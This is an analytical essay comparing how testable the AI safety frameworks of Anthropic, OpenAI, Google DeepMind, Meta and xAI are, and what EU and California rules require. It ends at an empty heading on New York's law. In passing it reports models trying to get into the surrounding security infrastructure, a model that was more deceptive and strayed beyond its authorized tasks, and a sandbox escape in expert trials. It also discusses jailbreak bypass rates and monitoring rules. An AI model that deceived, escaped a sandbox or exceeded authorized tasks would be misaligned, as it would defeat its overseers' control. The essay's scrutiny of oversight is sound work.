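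The threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons improved more clearly. Version 3.0 referred to models that could "significantly help" capable groups. Since version 3.3, Anthropic has asked whether a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs could use the model to do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Two reviewers could still disagree, but they would be judging the same team against the same baseline.

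In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration from AI at less than a factor of 2. METR, the outside evaluator, saw a private version of the report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had crossed the research threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures and thought the public version understated the acceleration. "Less than 2" was accurate, but a reader would have reacted differently to 1.97.

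Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the threshold hadn't been crossed by then. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that a separate METR study of the company's research in October estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. That baseline differs from the policy's, but a range that wide, with values above and below 2, shows why a threshold of 2 didn't settle the matter. Anthropic never specified how sure it must be about whether the threshold has been crossed. It could, for example, treat the threshold as crossed unless it is 90 percent confident that the true figure is lower.

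METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers had little chance to judge for themselves. Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping other developers move faster.

On 10 November, Anthropic declared in an amendment to its stock market listing prospectus that the threshold had been met. It based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current ones. The day before, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. As Zinner explains, both statements can be true. Allowing the company to act on expectations is sensible, because a faster pace shows up in benchmarks only after the research has happened.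 But Anthropic did not publish enough of its forecasts for outsiders to check them.

The policy is also unclear about what happens once Anthropic meets the threshold. Anthropic can meet it through its general pace of progress, but the commitments to delay apply to a particular "highly capable" model that has crossed it. The commitment that applies when Anthropic is in the lead also covers a model that it will "imminently develop", so it could take effect before such a model exists. Anthropic said only that it was evaluating the implications.

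The declaration somewhat supports the argument about incentives, since Anthropic admitted reaching a threshold when the admission had relatively minor consequences for the company. However, the admission appeared in a document for investors, where misleading omissions carry legal risks, so the new policy may not be the reason for it.

### Whether a written criterion caused the November delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 technical employees away from capabilities work. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports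 that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

No published criterion seems to have required the training delay. Anthropic had declared its research threshold met 20 days before the announcement, but its plans for that stage consist of security research, record-keeping, testing and reports. The first commitment to delay applies only if there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, and Amodei describes a race in which competitors usually are. The second applies only if there is strong evidence that all of them are careful. The remaining promise, to "strongly consider" a pause in other cases, is consistent with the delay but didn't require it.

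Amodei's explanation also suggests a discretionary decision. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, he writes that the company "recently decided" to require a higher standard than it had at the time, and that no safety or security incident prompted this. Anthropic may have a detailed internal version of that standard, but if it set the standard after examining its own position, it was not applying a limit fixed in advance.

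The delay is still evidence in the company's favor. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) had concluded from the original October prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. A month later it did, nine months after dropping its promise to pause. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but argues for slowing down enough to proceed safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. The consequence is clear, but the condition is a change in the company's own beliefs.

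Without a published standard, outsiders can't tell whether the delay has achieved its purpose. Anthropic might start training in January because its security is good enough, or only because the planned date has arrived. It also plans a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), but the framework could consist of proposals for governments and not change the company's own training schedule.

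Anthropic can write more testable goals. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in February 2026 it set a goal of developing an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to find them. The goal had a deadline of 1 January 2027 and called for a report comparing the two sets of findings. Anthropic completed the goal on 6 October. The company judged its own success, and missing the goal would not have stopped a release, but readers knew what the company was trying to do and by when.

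A similar sentence about the delay might read:

> We will not begin pretraining until a team of outside security experts, given four weeks and the access of an ordinary employee, has tried and failed to copy our current model's weights. The team will publish its verdict before training starts.

This criterion covers only security, and one for alignment would be harder to write. But if Anthropic had published the security criterion in November, anyone could have checked in January whether the team had delivered a verdict and what it was.

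## Reading the plans of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all replaced their safety plans between April and June 2026. OpenAI still uses its April 2025 plan, although it announced last August that it would change it. SaferAI found no numerical risk tolerance in any of the four companies' 2025 plans, but a reader can still apply the five questions about acceptance criteria to the companies' firmest clauses.

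### OpenAI's duty to halt

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two capability thresholds. A model at the "High" level significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases the model. A model at the "Critical" level creates a new kind of danger, so OpenAI must also have sufficient safeguards during development.

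The strongest clause in OpenAI's plan requires it to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Many capability thresholds in safety plans lead only to another assessment. But OpenAI writes the standard that ends the halt and judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. Its definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but OpenAI sets no acceptable probability for such harm, so the definition doesn't settle whether the safeguards are sufficient.

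At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, which top management can reject. A committee of the board oversees the decision. The group starts from automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores fixed in advance that suggest a model may have reached a capability level. It then makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, so a high score alone isn't decisive. OpenAI also promises to choose an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard. It therefore commits to having pass marks, but the main text of the plan doesn't contain any.

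The most exact threshold is for self-improvement. A model reaches the Critical level if it cuts the time needed for a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, to a fifth of what equivalent progress took in 2024, and the pace lasts for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks per generation as an example. At that pace, the company would complete three generations in about three months, before anyone could say that the pace had lasted. OpenAI acknowledges that this is a lagging indicator and pairs it with an earlier warning sign, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which has no numerical threshold. Anthropic's equivalent threshold is a doubling of progress, but Anthropic measures progress differently, so the figures alone don't show which company would have to act first.

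### When a rival's model counts

OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that lowering them won't "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

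Outsiders could easily check the public acknowledgment. The last condition is weaker than it sounds because it depends on how good the rival's safeguards are. If those stopped half of all attacks, OpenAI could satisfy the condition with safeguards that stopped 60 percent.

Competitors' models can also affect OpenAI's ordinary decisions about safeguards. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. The group could therefore accept weaker safeguards because a dangerous model is already available, without using the marginal-risk clause or meeting its conditions. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, so readers might still find out. To make sure they do, OpenAI could require a public acknowledgment whenever a competitor's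 model affects the result.

### What the plan decided about Astra

Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical level. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that on 6 August the company concluded it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. *Path to Astra* (2026) announced the final decision less than four weeks later, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed within days.

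| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical ability; began requiring monitoring whenever Astra used tools |
| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted a large run that it had paused |
| 1 September | Placed Astra at the Critical level and declared its safeguards sufficient for release |
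| 3 September | Published Astra's system card |

A model meets the cybersecurity threshold if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working attacks on them without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out new strategies against well-defended targets when given only a goal.

OpenAI's published evidence mostly concerns the first. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, but that test uses known flaws, and OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen some of them in training. It built a new test from 20 serious, more recently published flaws in V8, a browser component that runs JavaScript. While taking that test, Astra found and used two unknown flaws. In trials led by experts, it also escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. On a hardened operating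 system, it went from an ordinary user account to full control.

This is strong evidence about a browser and an operating system. But the plan doesn't specify how many systems count as "many", and OpenAI based its conclusion on the investigation as a whole. The vagueness did little harm here because OpenAI chose the stricter category, but a company that wanted to avoid that category could have argued from the same results that two systems aren't many.

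The threshold led OpenAI to extend its monitoring on 7 August and meant that the safeguards had to be sufficient during development as well as at release. The pause in training is harder to attribute to the plan because, according to OpenAI, it followed the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra.

The duty to halt may not have applied in August, since OpenAI hadn't yet concluded that Astra was at the Critical level. When OpenAI announced that conclusion, it said in the same post that the safeguards were good enough to release the model. So OpenAI never publicly declared a model Critical and its safeguards insufficient at the same time. Outsiders haven't seen the clause stop anything, though it may have encouraged the company to strengthen its protections early.

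OpenAI also judged the safeguards sufficient without publishing a pass mark. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals are only the first layer of protection, and if the overall bypass rate had to be 1 percent, the classifiers and monitoring behind them would need to catch about 88 percent of the attempts Astra doesn't refuse. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give a target bypass rate, so readers can see that Astra improved but not whether 91.5 percent was a pass.

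OpenAI also built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face incident. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to get into the surrounding security infrastructure in 56 percent of trials, and Astra never did. The announcement doesn't give the number of trials, so readers can't work out how often Astra might still misbehave.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

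On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks.

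Deception can weaken the case for a model's safeguards, even though it isn't one of the three abilities the plan tracks. One argument OpenAI allows for a highly capable model is that it has shown "sufficiently minimal indications" of misaligned behavior. A more deceptive model would undermine that argument, so the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with the plan. However, the plan gives no value for "sufficiently minimal", and it doesn't include the company standards Jain mentioned.

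This is good evidence that OpenAI will hold back a model, but it doesn't make the plan any easier to enforce. Outsiders can't tell how much deception was too much, or whether GPT-6.2 Astra had to meet the same standard before its release in November.

### Whether OpenAI has a new plan

OpenAI does not appear to have published its promised revision. Constantin (2026) described the change as a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, but OpenAI said only that it would "evolve" the plan. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no new version between 7 October and 9 November, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still assesses models against the High and Critical levels.

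In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the plan before any of its models reached the Critical level. Astra reached that level before the update, so OpenAI made its first decision about a Critical model under rules it had expected to revise. This didn't break a promise, because OpenAI had only stated an expectation.

One rule in the August announcement is easier to test than anything in the plan's main text. When OpenAI's monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, even if they have acknowledged the alert. But the company describes this as its current implementation and could change the time limit without amending the plan.

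OpenAI (2026) introduced a second plan, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May to meet new legal requirements, and said that the older plan remains the foundation of its approach. Under the new framework, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels" unless it adds measures that "sufficiently minimize risk". Neither phrase has a number, so the rule depends on the same undefined judgment as the older plan.

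The second plan does cover smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, though it sets no limit on their probability either. More usefully, it adds a commitment by OpenAI to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might no longer hold. These conditions resemble findings that would defeat a safety case. Publishing them would let outsiders notice when one occurred.

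### Google DeepMind's security standard

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 April 2026, and still listed it as the latest version in July. The framework (Google DeepMind, 2026) is based on capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks without further protections. When a model reaches one of these levels, the company reviews a safety case for it. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), announcing the previous version, wrote that its assessments include "explicit determinations of risk acceptability".

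Requiring someone to make the determination openly helps, because a company can otherwise drift into accepting a risk without ever deciding to. But a promise to decide whether a risk is acceptable is a process promise, and Google DeepMind could keep it while approving every model.

Google DeepMind's most testable standard is for security, because a specialist could compare the company's controls with RAND's security scale, which the company didn't write. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis published on Substack, explains that the update raised the standard for misuse risks to a new "Security Level 2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups to the second level of RAND's scale. By contrast, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 standard in 2025, though the two standards also differ in other ways.

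The security standard covers only part of the danger. It protects against theft of the model but doesn't limit the help that an ordinary customer can get from using it.

Version 3.1 also adds a second set of levels, called tracked capability levels, and merges the risks from misalignment with those from models that do machine learning research. The added levels create more occasions to examine a model, but they don't limit how much risk may remain afterward. Because of the merger, older criticisms of the misalignment levels may no longer apply. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the update an improvement overall, but describes its governance section as thin and notes that the plan still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

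### Meta's named catastrophes

On 8 April 2026, Meta replaced its Frontier AI Framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, as it announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The new plan starts from specific catastrophes and works back to the abilities that could cause them. The catastrophes include the spread of known biological or chemical weapons to people with low or moderate skill, automated attacks on unknown flaws in popular software, and the loss of Meta's ability to monitor a running AI system. For each catastrophe, Meta describes at least one threat scenario that could lead to it.

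Meta then sorts models into three tiers:

- **Moderate or lower:** The model could not "substantially contribute" to any scenario. Meta may deploy it.
- **High:** Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario. Meta may deploy the model only with safeguards that reduce its risk to the moderate tier.
- **Critical:** Continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could "uniquely enable" one in a way that Meta can't mitigate in the planned setting. The restrictions then cover development too.

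"Uniquely enable" would be a poor test by itself, because a model would no longer meet it once a competitor offered an equivalent. The High tier largely solves this problem for releases by requiring safeguards for a model that contributes substantially, even if a competitor's model could do the same. The word "uniquely" therefore mainly affects whether the restrictions also apply during development.

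Meta's choice of baseline also helps, because it avoids much of the problem of risk creep. Meta's plan includes a catastrophe only if people could not already cause it with existing tools and "without access to general-purpose AI". Other companies' AI models don't raise that baseline, so Meta can't exclude a catastrophe on the grounds that a competitor's model already makes it possible.

Meta's strongest clause is its rule for the High tier. Safeguards must make a dangerous model about as safe as one that never needed them, which is more definite than OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize". The consequence is also firm, since Meta may proceed "only if" it has defined, implemented and validated the safeguards. But the clause doesn't give a value for "substantially". If a model raised the chance that a novice could make a weapon from 1 percent to 2 percent, one reviewer might emphasize that the chance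 had doubled and another that it had risen by one percentage point.

Meta doesn't fix its tests in advance, because it expects the right ones to change. Before a release, it usually uses a threat modeling exercise to assess the remaining risk. The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk then decides whether to approve the model or ask for more work. Meta promises a report on each release with the results and its reasons, so outsiders can at least examine the argument.

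One of Meta's scenarios does contain a number. In it, a model finds and exploits software flaws that would take a team of human experts a month or more to find, and does so for "significantly less" cost or time. A model that did this in a day would clearly qualify, but one that took three weeks might not. Meta describes the resulting catastrophe more vaguely, as large-scale casualties or "significant financial loss". That loss could be one company's ransom payment or the failure of a country's banks.

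Meta's plan also has two conflicting rules for Critical models. Its table of tiers allows development to continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", but the text below requires safeguards that bring the risk down to the moderate tier or lower. The second rule is stricter, and it is unclear which one prevails. Oddly, Meta also makes a more conditional security promise for the more dangerous models. It promises protections against theft for High models without qualification, but for Critical models only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable".

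### xAI's two numbers

xAI went further than the other three companies by publishing two pass-fail limits and then dropped them. They were the ones that the Future of Life Institute had noticed in its August plan: an answer rate below 1 in 20 on restricted questions and a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK. In a version last updated on 30 December 2025, xAI (2025) called them its "risk acceptance criteria" for deployment. The restricted questions came from an internal test that xAI developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization. MASK compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

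Each limit has a quantity, a value and a consequence, but the method is less complete. For the first limit, xAI didn't specify whether the testers would try jailbreaks or just ask the questions, which could change the result a lot. It also didn't name an outside judge. Even so, anyone who saw a result of 6 percent would know the model had failed.

These numbers still aren't risk tolerances, because neither one limits the chance or severity of harm. Suppose the first test has 100 restricted questions, four of which cover everything someone needs to know about a particular pathogen. A model that answers those four and refuses the rest scores 4 percent and passes. Another model might fail by answering six questions that are useless to an attacker. xAI would need a risk model to estimate the chance of harm from the answer rate.

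The honesty limit is even less directly tied to a risk. A model that lies in 49 of 100 trials passes, and xAI did not estimate how a lower rate would change the chance of losing control of a model. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on LessWrong, calls the two limits nearly meaningless and argues that meeting them is little evidence of safety.

The same post criticizes how xAI handled Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programming. xAI reported the model's MASK result and wrote that it posed no serious concern because the company didn't expect people to use the model as a general assistant. The limit had no exception for programming models, and the post treats the result as a breach. It also criticizes xAI for not reporting whether the model met the limit on restricted questions. Because the plan contained numbers, a critic could make both points briefly, so even these weak limits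 made the company easier to hold to account.

Whether a model stays within xAI's limit depends heavily on the choice of test, as results for a later model show. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (April 2026) reports that the model complied with almost no harmful requests in ordinary chat and with 1 or 2 percent when users tried jailbreaks. On AgentHarm, which tests whether a model will carry out harmful tasks using tools, the failure rate was 30 percent. That is six times the 1-in-20 limit, but it didn't count as a breach because the limit covered only questions about biology and chemistry.

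### What xAI changed

xAI's plan began as a draft in February 2025. xAI (2025) said the draft would apply only to future models that weren't yet in development and promised an updated version within three months, but the update took six. That deadline was one of the few promises in the draft that anyone could check by date alone.

In the August version, xAI (2025) wrote that it "may utilize" quantitative thresholds, but it stated the acceptance criteria without that qualification. In the December version, it kept both limits and promised to add more, tied to other benchmarks.

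The plan that took effect six months later, on 30 June 2026, contains neither limit. In it, xAI (2026) promises to proceed only if it has determined that a model's risks are "acceptable". This plan has probably replaced the December version, since it has the same title and a later date. However, the December version was written for California's law, while the June version uses terms from the European code. It is unclear from the June text whether the old limits still apply in California.

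The new promise is broader than the old one, covering development as well as release, and four areas of risk rather than two test scores. xAI also says it will estimate the probability and severity of each risk, which a risk tolerance requires, but it sets no limit on either. In December, a model that answered 6 percent of the restricted questions would have failed, whereas under the June plan xAI could decide that the same result was an acceptable risk.

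xAI also writes that it will review "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" when deciding whether to accept a risk, but its plan doesn't set out any tiers. The same sentence appears in OpenAI's second plan, published a month earlier, which does. Whatever the explanation, a reader of xAI's plan can't find out which tiers the company will review.

The table lists the firmest clause in each plan and the limit that xAI removed. That limit has the clearest value of the five, but it is only distantly related to the harm.

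| Clause | Quantity | Value | Measure | Judge | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Critical cybersecurity | Ability to find and exploit unknown flaws | "Many" hardened critical systems | Tests, expert trials and overall judgment | Management, advised by an internal group | Halt development until OpenAI specifies a Critical standard |
| Google DeepMind: security for misuse risks | Protection against theft of the model | Security Level 2+ | Comparison with an adapted RAND level | The company | Depends on the company's view of whether the risk is acceptable |
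| Meta: High tier | Contribution to a threat scenario | Less than "substantial" | Threat modeling and tests that may change | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | No deployment until safeguards reduce the risk |
| xAI: December 2025 | Share of restricted questions answered | Below 1 in 20 | Internal test developed with SecureBio | xAI, by implication | No deployment |
| xAI: June 2026 | Risk from the model | "Acceptable" | Tests, risk modeling and overall judgment | xAI | No development, release or use |

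## What the law requires of a plan, and what counts as a breach

A company that exceeds a limit in its own safety plan may now be breaking the law, depending on where it operates and how it worded the limit. Governments have kept the approach of the Seoul commitments, in which each company writes its own thresholds, and added penalties. The laws differ in how much a plan has to contain:

| Law | What it demands | Who sets the acceptable risk | Easiest breach to show |
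|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | A stated criterion, and no release if the model fails it | The company | The plan has no measurable tiers, or nobody decided that the risk was acceptable |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A published plan, and conduct that matches it | The company, if it chooses to | The company didn't do something specific that it had promised |
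| New York's RAISE Act, original text | A result: no release that creates an unreasonable risk | Ultimately a court | None is easy |
| New York's RAISE Act, final text, in force from January 2027 | Much the same as California | The company, if it chooses to | A missing plan or a late incident report |

### The European acceptance rules

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic risks" from the most capable general-purpose models, but gives little detail on how. The Code of Practice supplies that detail. The European Commission describes it as a voluntary tool that companies can use to show they comply with the Act.

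The rules on acceptable risk are in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Commitment 4, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* reproduces, sounds weak by itself. Companies commit to "deciding whether or not to proceed" on the basis of their findings, and a company could do that by deciding to proceed every time. The measures beneath it are firmer:

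1. The company defines tiers for each risk, based at least on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them.
2. It explains how it will use the tiers to judge whether each risk, and the model's overall risk, is acceptable. It must also justify that method.
3. It applies the tiers with a safety margin.
4. It goes ahead with development, release or use only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must first make them acceptable, which can mean adding safeguards, withholding the model or recalling it, and then repeat the assessment.

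Companies must use tiers for four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For other risks, they may use a different kind of criterion if tiers aren't suitable.

The margin has to allow for the chance that the model will improve after testing, that the tests missed some of its abilities, and that people will get around the safeguards. Suppose a company's top tier starts at a score of 60 percent on a virology test, and its earlier models gained up to 8 points once outsiders found better ways to prompt them. With a margin of 10 points, the company would treat any model that scores 50 percent or more as having reached the tier. The Code asks only for an "appropriate" margin, but a regulator could object to a margin of 2 points because earlier models had gained as many as 8.

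The Code does better on the five questions for acceptance criteria than any of the plans in the previous section. It requires a quantity, a value, a way to measure it and a consequence. The company still chooses the value and makes the first judgment. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that companies can't adjust their tolerance just before a release because they must define their criteria beforehand. They can still revise the plan between releases, so somebody has to compare the versions.

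A bigger weakness is that a company can define measurable tiers without setting a measurable limit on the risk it accepts. It could define its top tier as the point where novices complete a laboratory protocol twice as often with the model as without it, then call the risk at that tier acceptable "with appropriate safeguards". The company would then decide for itself what counts as appropriate. The Code requires a general description of the safeguards for each tier and a justification of the whole method. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could reject the justification if the company never explains how good the safeguards must be. If it accepts justifications without that explanation, companies can satisfy the Code without stating how much risk they tolerate.

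### What the AI Office can enforce

Most of the leading Western developers have signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. By August 2025, the list of signatories on the Commission's website (European Commission, 2025) included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. It still has to comply with the AI Act, and must show the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

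The Commission has been able to fine these companies since 2 August 2026, a year after their duties took effect. It can also demand documents, test a model, and require a company to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with revenue of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

The Commission would fine a company for violating the Act, not the Code. A signatory that departs from the Code loses its easiest way of showing compliance, but it could still argue that it had met the Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risk by other means. The strength of the case would depend on what went wrong:

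- If the plan has no measurable tiers, the AI Office can see that by reading it.
- If the company released a model without finding its risks acceptable, or after finding them unacceptable, its records should show it.
- If the company found the risks acceptable and was wrong, the AI Office has to attack the margin, the tests or the reasoning. Experts will disagree about all three.

The last case matters most for safety and is the hardest to prove, but the AI Office is much better placed to prove it than the public. Signatories must give the Office their full plans within five business days of adopting or updating them, and a report on each model. They only have to publish summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. A company can therefore follow the Code while showing the public very little. Mistral AI, a signatory, is on METR's list of companies without a published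 plan.

xAI's June 2026 plan refers to risk tiers that it doesn't set out. The version xAI gave the AI Office falls short of the Code if it also omits the tiers. xAI may be complying if that version includes them, but only the AI Office can tell.

### California's duty to follow your own plan

California's law requires less of a plan but makes the company's own words enforceable. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025), the full text of the law, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety plan. A large developer is one with yearly revenue above $500 million that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

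The plan must describe how the company "approaches" ten matters. These include defining thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applying safeguards, using outside assessors, and reviewing whether the safeguards are adequate before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The law doesn't set the thresholds, and it doesn't require the company to hold back a model that crosses one unless the plan requires it.

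The law defines catastrophic risk with some of the precision that the plans lack. The definition covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The definition sets a severity but no probability, much like OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

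The law also sets the baseline for measuring risk. A company may ignore the risk from information that is already public in a similar form, but only if the source is something "other than a foundation model", meaning a general-purpose AI model. As under Meta's plan, a company therefore cannot ignore a risk because a rival's chatbot gives the same advice.

A company that doesn't follow its own plan faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is. The same maximum applies to a missing document, an unreported incident or a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. Only the state's Attorney General can sue. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million while the bill was under discussion, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

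A breach may be harder to discover than to punish. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. This is largely right, since the law requires no audit, but it gives the authorities more sources of information than ARI's list suggests. Companies must publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and keep the unredacted versions of their documents for five years. Employees who work on these risks can report a violation to the Attorney General, and the company may not retaliate.

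Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, see more merit in the approach because officials don't yet know which rules would work and companies have much of the expertise. The law therefore relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. It should also produce evidence for better laws later. They acknowledge that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, and say the state must still decide how detailed a safety plan should be. That decision largely determines whether officials can verify what companies claim, because they can't check a claim that has no definite content.

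### Whether the law rewards vague plans

Suppose two companies each release a model whose safeguards let through 3 percent of jailbreaks. The first had promised not to release a model if an outside laboratory measured more than 1 percent. The second had promised to release only models with "adequate" safeguards. The first company has clearly violated SB 53. The second has taken the same risk, but to prove a violation the Attorney General would have to persuade a court that letting through 3 percent was inadequate, even though the plan never defined "adequate".

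Real promises vary in the same way. If each of these were in a company's California plan, the Attorney General's task would range from trivial to nearly impossible:

| Promise | What the Attorney General would have to prove |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: publish a Risk Report every three to six months | The dates of two reports |
| xAI, December 2025: no release if the model answers 1 in 20 restricted questions or more | xAI's own test result |
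| Meta: no release of a High model until safeguards bring its risk down to the moderate tier | The model could still "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe |
| xAI, June 2026: proceed only after determining that the risk is acceptable | Nobody made that determination |

Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own plan. A cautious lawyer would respond by removing firm promises. SB 53 excuses a false statement made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for a company that tries to follow its plan and fails. Finishing a round of tests three days late, as Anthropic did in 2024, could therefore be a violation, though presumably a minor one.

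The law also gives companies a reason to make promises about process rather than results. A company controls whether it commissions a jailbreak test, but not whether the testers succeed. A lawyer could therefore approve a very specific promise to run the test and still object to a promise that limits the result. The resulting plan would look precise and be easy to enforce, but would never require the company to hold back a model.

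Companies can also reduce their legal risk by keeping their more ambitious promises in a separate document. Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI has its Frontier Governance Framework. If a court treats only the compliance document as the legally required plan, breaking a promise in the other document may not be a violation. The ban on misleading statements would still apply, so a company that missed its voluntary limit and then told the public it had met it could be liable whichever document contained the limit.

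But the law doesn't explain most of the vagueness. SB 53 had not yet taken effect in October 2025, and SaferAI found no numerical risk tolerance in plans published before then. The maximum penalty is also small, at less than 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for any company the law's planning duty covers and 0.01 percent for one with revenue of $10 billion. Investor lawsuits and damage to a company's reputation are probably stronger reasons for caution, and both risks existed before the law.

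xAI's plans point in both directions, since the company kept its two numerical limits in the version it wrote for California and dropped them from the next. Enforceability may have influenced the second decision, but xAI has not explained it.

SB 53 makes it easier to notice when a company loosens a limit in its plan, but doesn't prevent it. A company that materially changes its plan must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law has no explicit rule that the old limit applies until publication. A company could argue that it raised its limit on 1 March, before releasing a model on 2 March that failed the old limit, and published the change on time on 31 March. The Attorney General could reply that the company still had to follow the published plan on 2 March. Requiring companies to publish a looser limit before it takes effect would settle the matter.

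SB 53 does set a minimum level of specificity, because its penalties cover failing to publish a compliant document. A plan that said only "we take thresholds seriously" would fall short because it would not describe how the company defines them. The Attorney General could raise that minimum by challenging the vaguest plans first. A more reliable solution would be to require each plan to state a value, a method and a consequence for each threshold, and to reduce penalties for companies that promptly report their own minor breaches. Vague wording would then be a violation in itself, as it arguably is under the EU Code. SB 53 does not expressly let any agency set such requirements, so California would probably need to amend it.

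### The limit that New York removed

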